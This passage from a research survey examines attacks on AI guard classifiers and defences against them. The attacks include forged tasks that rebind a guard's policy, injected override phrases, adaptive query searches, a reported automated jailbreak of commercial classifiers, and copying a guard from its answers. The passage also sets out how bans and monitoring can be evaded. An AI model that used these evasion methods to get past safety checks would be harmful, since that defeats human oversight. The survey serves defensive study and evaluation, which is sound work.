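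Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter guard, did no better in the small check, even though it uses a fixed taxonomy rather than a developer-written policy. It flagged 29 of the 30 requests. A forgery in its own format got all 29 through, while a plain claim of safety got none through. Kanwat doesn't call this rebinding, because the forged markers may have broken the hosting provider's chat template.

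### Identical text for Jev, language models and classifiers

Forged tasks must fit each guard's format, so GuardRebind can't give every guard the same text. *Same Attack, Different Judge* keeps the attacker's text fixed, along with the decision thresholds wherever the output allows. Its language-model judges are GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three GLM models, and its classifiers are the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and Meta's Prompt Guard 2.

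In the input-moderation test, Jev and the five judges answer four yes/no questions about hazards and rate the severity of the request. Eight forgeries added structured fields or messages to the input, such as the result of an invented safety check. None of them got any of the 79 harmful requests that Jev had flagged past it. The study gives an interval of 0% to 0% for the forgeries' success rate, which is too narrow because resampling a list of zeros can only produce zeros. With 79 requests, the true rate could be nearly 5%.

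Similar forgeries reached 9% on GPT-6 Astra. This may not be an effect of the attack, because GPT-6 Astra changed its decision on 7.5% of unaltered inputs when the researchers resent them. Jev changed its decision on 1.0%, but it over-refused more, flagging 27% of harmless requests, compared with 9% to 17% for the five judges.

In the phishing test, by contrast, 19% of the emails that Jev had flagged got through with a forged moderation result, 24% with a forged result from an earlier filter, and 29% with both. Using both got 33% through on GPT-6 Astra and 28% on GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 11% on the GLM models. Jev had flagged just 62 emails, so the interval around its 29% is wide, from 18% to 40%.

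Forged fields that gave a verdict on the email had some effect, while those that only claimed an administrator's approval or imitated a system message reached 3% to 5%. Perhaps the models treated the verdict as one more piece of evidence. Email systems attach the results of earlier checks to messages, so a forged result may look more normal in an email than in a chat message. The study's own explanation is that input moderation has explicit rules to check, while phishing calls for an overall judgment. The evidence for that distinction comes from a single phishing dataset.

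Phishing gives the most direct comparison between a fixed-taxonomy guard and models that read their question at run time, because Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2 can't answer the input-moderation questions and weren't included in that comparison. The training-example statement made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had flagged (about 32 of 52). The same statement had no effect on Jev and got 0% to 28% past the language-model judges. Llama Guard 3 gave the same answer every time to unaltered emails, so random variation doesn't explain the change.

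This is the opposite of what the policy-sensitivity claim predicts, but phishing is an awkward test for Llama Guard 3. It flagged 52% of phishing emails and 10% of legitimate ones, while no other system in the comparison flagged more than 1% of legitimate emails. A guard that performs this poorly on the task may change its verdict for almost any reason.

A similar statement raised Prompt Guard 2's detection rate from 66% to 100%, but on tool results containing injected instructions, not on phishing emails. The study suggests that a model trained to find injections treats a sentence about the input as a sign of an injection.

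### Explicit orders often backfire

In other tests, attack text addressed to the guard model sometimes helped it detect the attack. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) tested its guard for web-browsing agents on malicious pages with an added order to return a negative verdict. Detection didn't fall, and it sometimes rose.

In *Decision Hijacking*, Wu and Lim (2026) found the same tendency in Jev when it chose an agent's next action. They rebuilt 510 cases from InjecAgent, a benchmark of injected instructions in tool results, so that Jev could finish the user's task, repeat the previous tool call or take the attacker's action. With the original injected requests, Jev chose the attacker's action in 9 cases (1.8%). Adding a phrase that told Jev to ignore its previous instructions reduced this to zero.

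Jev's probabilities moved more than its choices. The plain request raised the average probability of the attacker's action by 0.043, and the version with the override phrase raised it by 0.009. In a similar test, *Same Attack, Different Judge* found a rise of 0.064 for Jev, more than four times the largest rise for any language-model judge. That comparison is rough because the language models wrote their own probability estimates as part of their answers. No system chose the attacker's action more than 1% of the time, so a test that counts only final decisions can miss a model's sensitivity to injected text.

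These tests don't show how the designs rank, because choosing an action is a different task from judging whether text is unsafe. Wu and Lim explicitly decline to compare Jev's overall security with that of generative models.

An argument can get a prompt past a guard when an order doesn't. In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put Jev behind a proxy server's official guardrail and sent it a well-known jailbreak prompt. Jev gave the prompt a jailbreak score of 2.5, above the blocking threshold of 2. After they inserted an argument that the request was acceptable, the score fell to about 1.8 and the prompt got through in all three trials. The argument used terms close to the guardrail's own published description of an acceptable message, which suggests how a written policy could help an attacker. However, the result comes from one prompt, which they chose after screening several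 variants, and they didn't report a control with neutral text.

Hu and colleagues attacked Jev with 12 types of edit. Their first attempt, before any refinement, changed 13.1% of the decisions that Jev had got right. They also refined edits against Jev and sent them once to eight open typed models, which lost 34.0% to 51.7% of their correct decisions.

Two of those eight models compare numerical representations of the input and the answers, and don't follow instructions. Planted commands changed 44.0% and 48.9% of their correct decisions, compared with 59.3% to 84.2% for the other six. This fits the idea that the ability to follow instructions adds to the risk, but the two models were right only about half the time before any attack. They also can't obey a command, so added text can evidently change a decision just by changing what the input resembles.

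### When clearing the message is correct

A bypass rate is valid only if the right verdict is still "unsafe" after the attacker adds text. Keeping the harmful request word for word doesn't guarantee this, because the added text can change the overall request.

In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, the strongest attack on input moderation kept each harmful request intact but asked only why someone might do such a thing, for a slide teaching people to recognise the warning signs. With this attack, 56% of the requests that GPT-6 Astra had flagged got past that model, compared with 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 15% to 28% for the GLM models and 9% for Jev.

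Many of these verdicts may be right. The severity question is how much harm would follow if the assistant complied with the message. If a user asks why people commit burglary, complying means explaining motives, which does little harm. Jev seems to score the harmful request quoted inside the message, while the language models score the answer the user requested. Both readings are defensible, and a developer could choose between them by writing a more precise policy.

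A follow-up experiment supports this interpretation. The researchers tested the teaching purpose and the request for reasons separately:

| Text added to the request | Jev | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching purpose only | 0% | 6% | 5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Request for reasons only | 0% | 56% | 57% | 53% | 55% | 32% |
| Both | 9% | 56% | 54% | 26% | 26% | 15% |

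Stating a respectable purpose did almost nothing by itself, and on the GLM models it made the request for reasons less effective. The version with the purpose alone also asked for full detail, so it was a somewhat harsh test. Still, the language models responded mainly to a real change in what the user was asking for, rather than being taken in by the purpose.

It's unclear whether clearing these messages was a mistake, because the researchers didn't pass them to an assistant to check whether it gave only reasons or also explained the method. Jev's resistance is also weaker than the 9% figure suggests, because the request for reasons alone lowered its average severity rating from 2.53 to 2.23, just above the blocking threshold of 2.

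Hu and colleagues dealt with the same problem by reviewing their attacks and discarding those that might have changed the correct answer, which left 5,586 of 7,802. For attacks that added a misleading answer option, the review lowered the measured success rate on Jev from 38.4% to 8.3%. In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) count a changed decision as legitimate only if someone authorised to change the facts of the case has done so.

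The labels for GuardRebind's forged tasks are more reliable than those for attacks that reframe the request. A harmless sentence after a request for help with a crime doesn't make the request less harmful, so a guard that clears the message is wrong.

### Size, format, task and clean recall

Size is the most obvious confound in GuardRebind. The two policy-conditioned guards have 3 and 20 billion parameters, while none of the three fixed-taxonomy guards has more than 2 billion. If larger guards resist attacks better, their size could hide an extra weakness caused by policy conditioning. OpenAI's chat tests suggest that larger guards do resist better, since its 120-billion-parameter guard resisted injection better than its 20-billion-parameter one. Kanwat didn't compare different sizes within a series.

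A larger guard doesn't always detect more attacks. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 71% of English prompt injections, the 1-billion-parameter version caught 68%, and the larger Llama Guard 4 caught 66%. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, however, the 86-million-parameter Prompt Guard 2 caught 64% of injections and the 22-million-parameter version caught 11%, at nearly the same false-alarm rate. Neither comparison measures how well the guards resist injected text that targets the guard itself.

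Format is harder to separate from policy conditioning, because a policy-reading guard's input format must include a place for the policy. But formats also vary among guards of the same type, and a forged task that imitates Shieldstral's format may look like ordinary text to Qwen3Guard. Giving both guards identical text would favour the one whose format it resembles less. Imitating each guard's own format, as Kanwat did, is fairer in one way, but the guards then face different attacks.

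Jev's results on moderation and phishing show that the task can matter as much as the guard. We would therefore learn very little from comparing a policy-conditioned guard on one task with a fixed-taxonomy guard on another.

Clean recall, which is one minus the clean miss rate, affects which items count toward a guard's bypass rate. In GuardRebind, Qwen3Guard's bypass rate covers 536 items and ShieldGemma's covers 168, presumably the more blatant ones. Kang and colleagues limited their test of false rule changes to items that every guard had flagged, but Kanwat didn't limit the GuardRebind comparison this way. False alarms also matter, as they did for WildGuard, and Qwen3Guard flags 28% of harmless items.

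Training on attacks could outweigh all of these. *WARD* (2026), which presents another guard for web agents, reports that existing guards detected far fewer malicious pages once injected text targeted the guard. WARD, trained against such text, kept a nearly perfect detection rate. WARD's developers ran this test themselves, but it shows why a difference between two finished guards might have nothing to do with how they receive their policies.

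There is some evidence that guards that read a policy can perform well under attack. Suleymanov and colleagues built a system in which gpt-oss-20b consults a written policy. It flagged 95.7% of the harmful replies in their full set of jailbreak attacks and cleared 89.1% of the acceptable ones, the best overall result in their comparison. But those jailbreaks targeted chat models and were not meant to change the guard's rules.

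### What a clean test would need

Hu and colleagues compared two versions of a 2-billion-parameter typed model that differed only in a final stage of reinforcement learning. On the 4,380 attacks that applied to both, attacks succeeded 45.7% of the time against each version. The interval for the difference ran from −0.5 to +0.6 points, so this stage had essentially no effect on robustness. A second pair also differed in whether the model reasoned before answering. Attacks succeeded 2.6 points more often overall against the reasoning version, and the whole increase came from planted commands, which succeeded 7.5 points more often.

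The same approach would work for policy conditioning. Researchers would train two copies of one base model with the same input format, one on many policies and the other on a single policy. They would then adjust the thresholds so that both guards raise false alarms equally often, and test both under the single policy. Only items that both guards flag without an attack should count.

The attacks should include a false exception to the rules and neutral text of the same length. Neither GuardRebind nor *Same Attack, Different Judge* set out to test a false exception, although it is the attack that the policy-sensitivity claim is really about. Writing $b$ for the bypass rate, $P$ for the guard trained on many policies and $F$ for the guard trained on one, the quantity of interest is

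$$D = (b_{P,\text{claim}} - b_{P,\text{neutral}}) - (b_{F,\text{claim}} - b_{F,\text{neutral}})$$

Suppose the false exception gets 35% of the items past $P$ and 15% past $F$, while neutral text gets 5% past each. Then $D$ is 30 − 10 = 20 points, which would be good evidence for the claim. If the false exception and the neutral text both got 35% past $P$, the first bracket would be zero, and the guard would be fragile for some reason other than applying false rules.

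In the first example, 300 shared items would give $D$ a margin of error of about 8 points, assuming the four rates are independent, which is enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. Researchers should also train each guard several times from different random starting points, since runs of the same recipe can differ. A third guard that never receives policy text would help test the shared-stream claim.

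## Adaptive attacks by someone who can query the guard

Most of the bypass rates so far come from static attacks, which researchers fix in advance and send once. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries again after a failure and adjusts each new attempt based on how the guard responded to the last. The static bypass rate is a lower bound on the success rate of an attacker who starts with the static attack and keeps trying when it fails.

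Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that defences that stop nearly all attacks in public test sets are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four injection detectors and 71% of the time against the fourth. Most of these detectors are small trained classifiers that do not read a policy.

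### Fifty attempts at 5% each

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $N = 50$, the chance that all 50 attempts fail is $0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$, so the attacker gets through about 92% of the time. Fourteen attempts give slightly better than even odds.

Real attempts are not independent, first because some requests are much harder to get through than others. Compounding the average success rate overstates the risk whenever requests differ in their chance of success. Suppose half of an attacker's requests have a 10% chance per attempt and the other half have none. The average is still 5%, but after 50 attempts at each request, nearly all of the first half and none of the second have succeeded, for a total of about 50%. If instead 5% of requests always get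 through and the rest never do, the total stays at 5% however many times the attacker tries.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation directly. They assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large $N$, the share of requests that have resisted every attempt is then roughly

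$$C\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on the attack, the model and the set of requests. Each doubling of the attempts multiplies that share by $2^{-\alpha}$. At $\alpha = 0.4$, a value they use in a simulation, doubling removes about a quarter of the remaining holdouts. Progress is slower than the simple formula implies, but it continues.

In tests of three attacks on two chat models, between 72% and 100% of 159 harmful requests succeeded within 1,000 attempts each, depending on the attack, the model and the classifier that judged success. Smaller tests can understate this risk. One common method estimates each request's chance of success from 100 attempts and assumes that a request with no successes will never succeed. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, this method predicted 77% success at 1,000 attempts, but the measured figure was 93%.

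The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than a trained attack on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Two guards with the same static bypass rate could likewise differ greatly after 50 attempts. However, Feng and colleagues tested no guards, and they still model attempts within each request as independent.

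That assumption often fails for guards. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Llama Guard 3 gave repeated emails the same verdict every time, so sending it 50 copies of a failed message counts as only one attempt. Rewordings that share a weakness also tend to fail together. The chance of success can also change between attempts, rising if the attacker learns from failures and falling to zero if the attacker is banned.

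### Weights, scores, verdicts and copies

Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have a model's weights, those who see its scores, and those who see only its final output. An attacker may also train a copy of the guard on the guard's answers.

| What the attacker holds | What an attempt reveals | What the operator can see |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The score, and which changes to the text would lower it | Only attempts on the live application |
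| Scores | How far the text moved the guard | Every query |
| Verdicts only | Whether the guard flagged the text | Every query |
| A trained copy | The copy's score, which may differ from the guard's | The queries that trained the copy, and the final attempts |

Attacks evade a guard much more often when the attacker can study it offline. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (2026) compared an attack optimised only against a chat model with one that also used the guard's weights, on the same budget. Llama Guard 4 flagged 91.7% of the harmful prompts under the first attack and none of 50 under the second. Llama Guard 3's detection rate fell from 100% to 2%. WildGuard still flagged 11 of the 50 under the second attack.

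The paper presents a rival defence. The two figures for Llama Guard 4 also may not be based on the same number of cases, because 91.7% of 50 is not a whole number. But a guard that flags nothing under attack has a bypass rate of 100% whatever its starting point. Llama Guard's fixed taxonomy evidently gave it no protection, and policy conditioning could hardly have made the result worse.

With gpt-oss-safeguard or Shieldstral, the attacker may also have to guess the developer's policy, though a rough guess is probably enough for a forged task.

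*PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) reported that attackers can also succeed without any access to the guard. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reported a 71% success rate against a guarded chat system the attackers could query, and 33% when they prepared the attack without access to it.

### What hiding the score achieves

A developer can easily stop returning scores. *Same Attack, Different Judge* tested how much this helps by running a small adaptive search against the typed model Jev and GPT-6 Astra. For each system, the researchers took the 50 blocked requests closest to the blocking threshold. The search tried phrases from a pool of nine, kept those that moved the decision in the attacker's favour, and used at most eight queries per request.

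| What the search could see | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 5 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| The decision only | 4 of 50 | 14 of 50 |

The gap between 5 and 11 could easily be chance. If both systems were equally vulnerable, a gap at least that large would appear about 17% of the time by Fisher's exact test. For the gap between 4 and 14, the figure is about 2%, so chance is a poor explanation for that gap considered alone. A version of the search run on phishing emails also succeeded more often against GPT-6 Astra (13 to 20 of 50 emails) than against Jev (6 to 7).

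Jev probably did resist this search better, but the test favours it. Most of the phrases came from attacks that already worked on language-model judges. GPT-6 Astra's decisions also vary when the input stays the same, and requests near the threshold are presumably the most likely to change. Some of GPT-6 Astra's failures might have happened even if the researchers had sent the same request again. A control with eight unaltered copies would show how many.

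Hiding the probabilities made no clear difference to success. The search did slightly worse without them on Jev and slightly better on GPT-6 Astra, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Successful searches on Jev did take fewer queries with the probabilities, a median of four instead of six. With nine phrases and eight queries, the search could try almost everything in the pool anyway. The probabilities should help more when an attacker has thousands of possible changes to try.

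The "decision only" condition was also fairly informative, because Jev's routing has intermediate outcomes. The attacker could tell that a phrase had helped when it moved a request from "block" to "review". A guard that only flags or clears would not reveal partial progress.

The search was also weak because it did worse than one sentence in its own pool. That sentence, which asks only for reasons, got 56% of GPT-6 Astra's flagged requests through by itself, or about 44 of 79. Even if it worked on all 29 requests left out of the search, it must have worked on at least 15 of the 50 that were included. The search managed 11 and 14. Perhaps the other phrases it kept made the sentence less effective. An adaptive result is therefore not necessarily an upper limit, and an attacker should try the best static attack before searching for another.

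An attacker who learns only whether each input was blocked can succeed with a much larger search. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in February 2026, describes an automated attack of this kind. It succeeded against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers after about 660,000 queries, costing $330, and against OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 after about 800,000 queries, costing $210.

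UK AISI graded the replies to new harmful questions by how much of the relevant technical detail they contained. The attack raised the average score behind Anthropic's classifiers from 0% to 25.5%, and to 68% with better prompting of the chat model. Behind OpenAI's classifier, the average was 75.6%. Since one attack worked on many questions, an attacker would not need to find a new one for each. Anthropic's system had previously withstood more than 3,700 hours of human testing with only one full success, so hiding the classifier's score probably made the system harder to break but did not prevent this attack.

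### Copying a guard from its answers

An attacker who cannot download a guard can try to imitate it. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on feedback from ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. They report a rule-matching rate above 0.92 for less than $85 in query costs.

The rate comes from a multiple-choice questionnaire about values, covering nine ethical and philosophical dimensions. Two chat models could agree on many of those questions even if neither had copied the other. A high rate therefore doesn't show whether the copy and the guard would flag the same message, which is what an attacker needs to know.

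The results on jailbreaks show a much larger gap. Yao and colleagues used Llama Guard to score the toxicity of replies, where lower is safer:

| System | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 |

The copies were far more permissive than the originals, but the scores were closer on a second dataset of prompt injections, at 0.164 and 0.219 for ChatGPT. The copies separated harmless from malicious prompts with 84% to 90% accuracy. This accuracy measures how well they detect attacks, so a copy could score well and still disagree with the original about the borderline messages an attacker cares about.

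The targets were whole chat systems, so a refusal could have come from the chat model or from a separate guard. The experiment therefore shows that someone can cheaply imitate part of a system's safety behaviour, but it doesn't measure how well attacks found on the copy would work on the original's guard.

Copying a policy-conditioned guard could be easier when its weights are public, because the attacker needs to reconstruct only the policy. Inferring a few hundred words of rules should take fewer queries than inferring an entire classifier. None of these studies tested this, and small differences in wording between the reconstructed policy and the real one might change the guard's decisions near the threshold.

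Yao and colleagues suggest three countermeasures but test none. An operator could monitor for sequences of queries that look like probing, withhold responses to suspicious queries or make them vague, or keep changing the guard's policy. Vague responses would also leave honest users unsure why the application had blocked them. Changing the policy is easy with a policy-conditioned guard and would outdate any policy an attacker had inferred, but it would do little against forged tasks, which barely depend on the policy's wording.

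### Adaptive tests of policy-conditioned guards

Researchers have run few adaptive tests on guards that read a policy. In a study of defences, Kanwat ran some on Shieldstral with 50 flagged items. *WARD* reports that attacks on existing web-agent guards succeed more often as the attacker gets more trials. The paper's static comparison includes gpt-oss-safeguard, but there is no known adaptive bypass rate for that guard.

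Any reported attack success rate should include the query budget. *AttriGuard* (2026), which presents a defence for tool-using agents, allows the attacker 200 full attempts per case and extends one test to 500 to check that the attack's low success rate was not simply due to a short search. For a policy-conditioned guard, reports should also state whether the attacker knows the policy, has a rough idea of it or has to infer it from verdicts, because this could change the result.

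### Rate limits, bans and monitoring

Money is a small obstacle in all of these studies. The complete search against Jev cost about $0.05 and took 200 seconds, while the same search against GPT-6 Astra took about 1,600 seconds. Guards that are faster and cheaper to run are also faster and cheaper to attack. Expertise is a larger obstacle. UK AISI spent months developing its attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with the institute's help.

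A rate limit could make the largest searches impractical. At 100 queries a day, 660,000 queries would take one account 18 years, though 1,000 accounts could finish in a week. The same limit would not hinder a search that needs eight queries.

Bans work differently because they limit how many times an attacker can fail. Suppose an operator closes an account after ten flagged messages, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success. The attacker has about a 40% chance of getting through before the ban. With five accounts, they have 50 attempts, and the chance rises to 92%. The protection depends mainly on how hard it is to open another account and whether the operator can link the accounts to one person.

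UK AISI developed its attack on accounts that were exempt from bans, and it notes that repeated flags would probably have got a standard account banned. The attack beat the classifiers, but its query counts don't show that an ordinary customer could have done so unnoticed. The institute recommends monitoring patterns across many interactions, because judging each message separately misses the many failed attempts that come before a success.

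False alarms limit how strict such a rule can be. At Jev's false-alarm rate of 27%, someone who sent 40 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would get about 11 flags and lose their account under the ten-flag rule. A security researcher or a novelist might send that many.

Monitoring also fails when the attacker searches for a working message outside the application. An attacker with downloaded weights can make every failed attempt in private and send only the finished message to the application. Closed weights don't fully prevent this, because an attacker can buy access to Jev directly and test messages there using the questions from the published guardrail recipe. Only Jev's vendor could notice that search. When the harmful text reaches an agent through a web page, the application may have no account to ban.

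## Defences and how they held up under adaptive attack

A forged task works because the guard treats the attacker's text as part of its own prompt. An obvious first defence is to tell the guard not to do this. Kanwat tried that on Shieldstral, along with several ways of cleaning up the document or separating it from the rest of the prompt, before trying retraining.

### Directives, escaping and fences

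An anti-injection directive is a sentence in the policy that tells the guard to ignore any instructions inside the document. Adding one did not change the bypass rate, as Kanwat had predicted. A forged task doesn't need to contain an instruction, so the guard can follow the directive fully and still grade the planted document.

Escaping means altering characters in untrusted text so that software can't mistake them for its own markup, as websites do with comments that contain HTML. Escaping the brackets around the labels left a bypass rate of 88%, though Kanwat had expected it to work. Deleting the labels left 91%, and marking the document's boundaries with a one-time random string left 93%.

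The bracket result makes sense, since forged labels had worked in seven styles. The deletion result is odd, because the same words without labels had cleared nothing. Perhaps the filter removed only the exact labels and left something that still looked like a heading. The fence probably failed because Shieldstral had never been trained to interpret one.

Measures of this kind work better against persuasion, at least until the attacker adapts. Wang and colleagues attacked the typed decision model Jev with outsiders' comments that argue for a wrong decision without adding any facts, and changed 34.7% of its correct decisions. They replayed the 75 successful attacks against each defence, then reran the attack search with the defence in place.

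| Defence | Replayed attacks blocked | Fall in successes once the attack adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model that comments are unverified opinions | 55% | 30% |
| Enclose the comments in markers | 57% | 30% |
| Replace every space in the comments with a marker | 49% | 24% |
| Repeat the task after the comments | 41% | 38% |
| Send low-confidence answers to a person | 64% | 38% |
| Discard comments that seem to change the rule | 65% | 62% |

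Each adaptive test used only about 60 items. With the first defence, for example, successful attacks fell from 20 to 14, and counts this small leave the ranking of the defences uncertain. But tests that replay attacks clearly overstate how much most of the defences help.

The defence in the last row, which is close to a detector for policy redefinition, asks Jev whether any comment changes or reinterprets the decision rule and discards the comments if so. It flagged 46 of the 51 replayed comments that reframed the rule. Under adaptive attack, 8 of 60 items still flipped, six of them through other kinds of argument. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how many helpful comments this filter would discard.

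### Boundary tokens

An attacker can type almost any delimiter made of ordinary characters. StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that Sizhe Chen and colleagues proposed for chat models in 2024, instead use reserved delimiters and train the model to ignore instructions in the data. Kanwat adapted this approach for a guard model.

The tokenizer keeps some tokens in reserve. Kanwat tokenizes the untrusted text separately, with recognition of reserved tokens switched off, then puts one unused reserved token before it and another after it. If an attacker types a reserved token's name, the tokenizer treats it as ordinary text. The attacker can still write forged labels inside the document but can't produce the token that marks its end.

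Without training, the boundary tokens did not lower the bypass rate, which was 76.8% with them and 75.0% without them. The model had never seen either token during pretraining, so it had not learned to treat them as the edges of a document.

Some guards also have few tokens suitable for this. On ShieldGemma 2B, ordinary text can still produce 242 of the 249 added tokens when recognition is off, because the tokenizer doesn't mark them as special. The same is true of 12 of the 26 added tokens on Qwen3Guard 0.6B. If a developer chose one of these tokens, an attacker could still close the document.

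### Segment-max training

Kanwat's main defence, segment-max self-distillation, trains the guard to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part. A frozen copy of the guard supplies the target scores, and a second copy learns from them.

For each training attack, the frozen copy scores the whole text and then scores the request and the planted document separately, with no forged labels around them. The target is the highest of these scores. If $f_0$ is the frozen guard's score, $c$ the whole text and $s_1, \dots, s_k$ its parts, the target $t$ is

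$$t = \max\{f_0(c),\, f_0(s_1),\, \dots,\, f_0(s_k)\}$$

Suppose the frozen guard scores the request alone at 0.98, the harmless decoy at 0.01, and the whole text at 0.02 because the forged task misleads it. The target is 0.98. The copy being trained then receives the whole text, including the forged labels, and training pushes its score towards 0.98. Its cross-entropy loss is about 3.83 if it also outputs 0.02, and about 0.10 if it outputs 0.98.

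The target doesn't depend on which part is the injection. If the harmless text comes first and the harmful text is in the forged document, the target is still 0.98, so the guard can't do well by ignoring everything after a forged label. Scoring the whole text matters when passages are harmful only in combination. Two passages that each score 0.10 separately but 0.90 together get a target of 0.90. The target reflects combined harm only if the frozen guard already detects it, and Kanwat didn't test attacks that split a request into innocent-looking pieces.

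The training set contained 5,000 harmful and harmless items. Each appeared once in plain form and twice with added text, usually a forged task. Another 1,250 harmless items, such as FAQs, forms and chat logs, had label-like structure, so that the guard wouldn't learn to flag text just because it contained labels. Training took about 17 minutes on one graphics card.

To test the result, Kanwat used forged tasks whose structure, decoys and queries were all absent from training. These tasks got past the original guard 75.0% of the time and past two separately trained versions 0.8% and 1.6% of the time. A version with boundary tokens was bypassed 0.9% of the time, so the tokens added almost nothing here. Kanwat designed this test after seeing a first round of results on the test data, but this matters less because the fall in bypass rate is so large.

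With no attack, Shieldstral flags only about 47% of the harmful texts in this sample, and training doesn't change that because the targets come from the same guard. Under attack, the defence cuts the total share of harmful texts missed from roughly 88% to 54%, counting both those the guard misses without an attack and those that bypass it because of the attack. That is almost as low as the miss rate with no attack, about 53%.

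### Did training make the guard worse?

Kanwat had set limits in advance on how much accuracy the version with boundary tokens could lose. AUROC, the chance that the guard scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one, could fall by at most 0.01, and recall by at most 2 points. This kind of test, called a non-inferiority test, succeeds only if the whole confidence interval lies inside the limit.

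AUROC fell by 0.010, with an interval from a fall of 0.041 to a rise of 0.021. Recall fell by 0.1 points, with an interval from a fall of 5.0 to a rise of 4.8. The test is inconclusive because the intervals include both no loss and losses well beyond the limits. The sample of 1,500 texts was too small, and bringing the recall interval inside its limit would take six or seven times as many. A text-by-text comparison might have needed fewer, since both guards scored the same sample, but the result files don't contain the individual scores.

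The effects on over-refusal were also small and uncertain. On OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, the original guard flagged 51.5%. The two trained versions without boundary tokens flagged 52.0% and 54.3%, and the second version's 2.8-point increase exceeds the 2-point limit for over-refusal. On XSTest, another such set, both versions flagged slightly fewer requests than the original guard.

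The same training also worked on the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, where the bypass rate for unfamiliar attack structures fell from 82.0% to 2.5%. But the share of harmless texts containing a forged task and a harmless decoy that the guard flagged rose from 2.4% to 22.5%. Qwen3Guard showed a similar rise, from 10.5% to 25.9%. On ordinary harmless texts, Llama Guard 3's false alarm rate fell from 16.9% to 15.0%.

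Kanwat doesn't know why. Training may have brought back some old false alarms. A forged task distracts a guard from harmless text as well as harmful text, so before training, Llama Guard 3 would have stopped wrongly flagging many items when a forged task followed them. After training, it considers the whole text again and would again make some of its old mistakes. Shieldstral's results don't fit this explanation well, since the trained versions flag about 5% of ordinary harmless texts but only 0.7% of those with a forged task. But the two sets contain different texts, and the second may simply be easier.

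### Simpler alternatives and a blind spot

Kanwat compared segment-max training with two defences that need no training. The structure detector flags any text that contains a label from a fixed list, and passes everything else to the guard. Run-time segment scoring cuts the text at the same labels, scores each piece and the whole, and takes the highest score. This applies the segment-max rule at run time, but requires an extra run of the guard for each piece.

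Ordinary adversarial training, the third alternative, uses the same examples as segment-max training but labels each one simply as harmful or harmless.

| Defence on Shieldstral | Bypass rate, unfamiliar forged tasks | Harmful texts flagged, no attack | Harmless texts flagged, no attack | Harmless structured texts flagged | Harm after a forged task flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 47.1% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 100% |
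| Structure detector | 23.2% | 47.9% | 5.9% | 58.6% | 100% |
| Run-time segment scoring | 23.4% | 47.1% | 5.9% | 9.8% | 100% |
| Segment-max training | 0.8–1.6% | 46.4–46.7% | 5.2–5.3% | 5.0% | 100% |
| Segment-max with boundary tokens | 0.9% | 46.9% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 100% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.9–1.1% | 83.3–84.6% | 12.6–14.9% | 0.0% | 8.0–8.6% |

The last row comes from an easier test, because Kanwat tested ordinary adversarial training only on decoys and queries that also appeared in training. On that test, segment-max training had a bypass rate of 1.2% to 2.0%. The 0.0% for structured texts also looks better than it should, because 380 of the 500 texts were in the training data.

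Both training-free defences stopped every forged task in a familiar style. Nearly all their failures came from two families with labels in other languages, because the list of labels was in English. A longer list would catch those two families, but defenders would have to think of each new style before attackers did. The detector also flags more than half of the harmless forms, FAQs and chat logs, which is far too many to use it for blocking.

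Ordinary adversarial training looks best in most of the table. It catches far more harmful text, though with more false alarms, and it flags less than 1% of OR-Bench-hard. The gain in detection probably comes from learning the true labels rather than from the defence against forgery, whereas segment-max training copies the old guard's scores, including its mistakes.

The problem is in the last column, which covers harmless text followed by a forged task containing harmful text. The original guard flagged all of these items. After ordinary adversarial training it flagged about 8%, presumably because a harmless item kept its "harmless" label in training even when the added text was harmful. The guard had learned to ignore whatever came after a forged label. Because an attacker chooses the order of the text, this defence replaces one vulnerability with another of about the same size.

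Kanwat saw the same blind spot in a variant of segment-max training whose target came only from the original item. That guard flagged only 0.8% of the texts with harm at the end. The guard with full segment-max training flagged all of them when the decoys were familiar and 95.5% to 98.7% when they were new. Ordinary adversarial training that labels a text "harmful" whenever any part is harmful would be worth trying. It might keep the better detection without the blind spot, but Kanwat didn't test it.

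### A search against the trained guard

The earlier attacks on the trained guard were static. Kanwat then ran three attacks on 50 harmful texts that the guard flags, assuming an attacker who has the trained weights, knows how the defence works and can see the guard's score.

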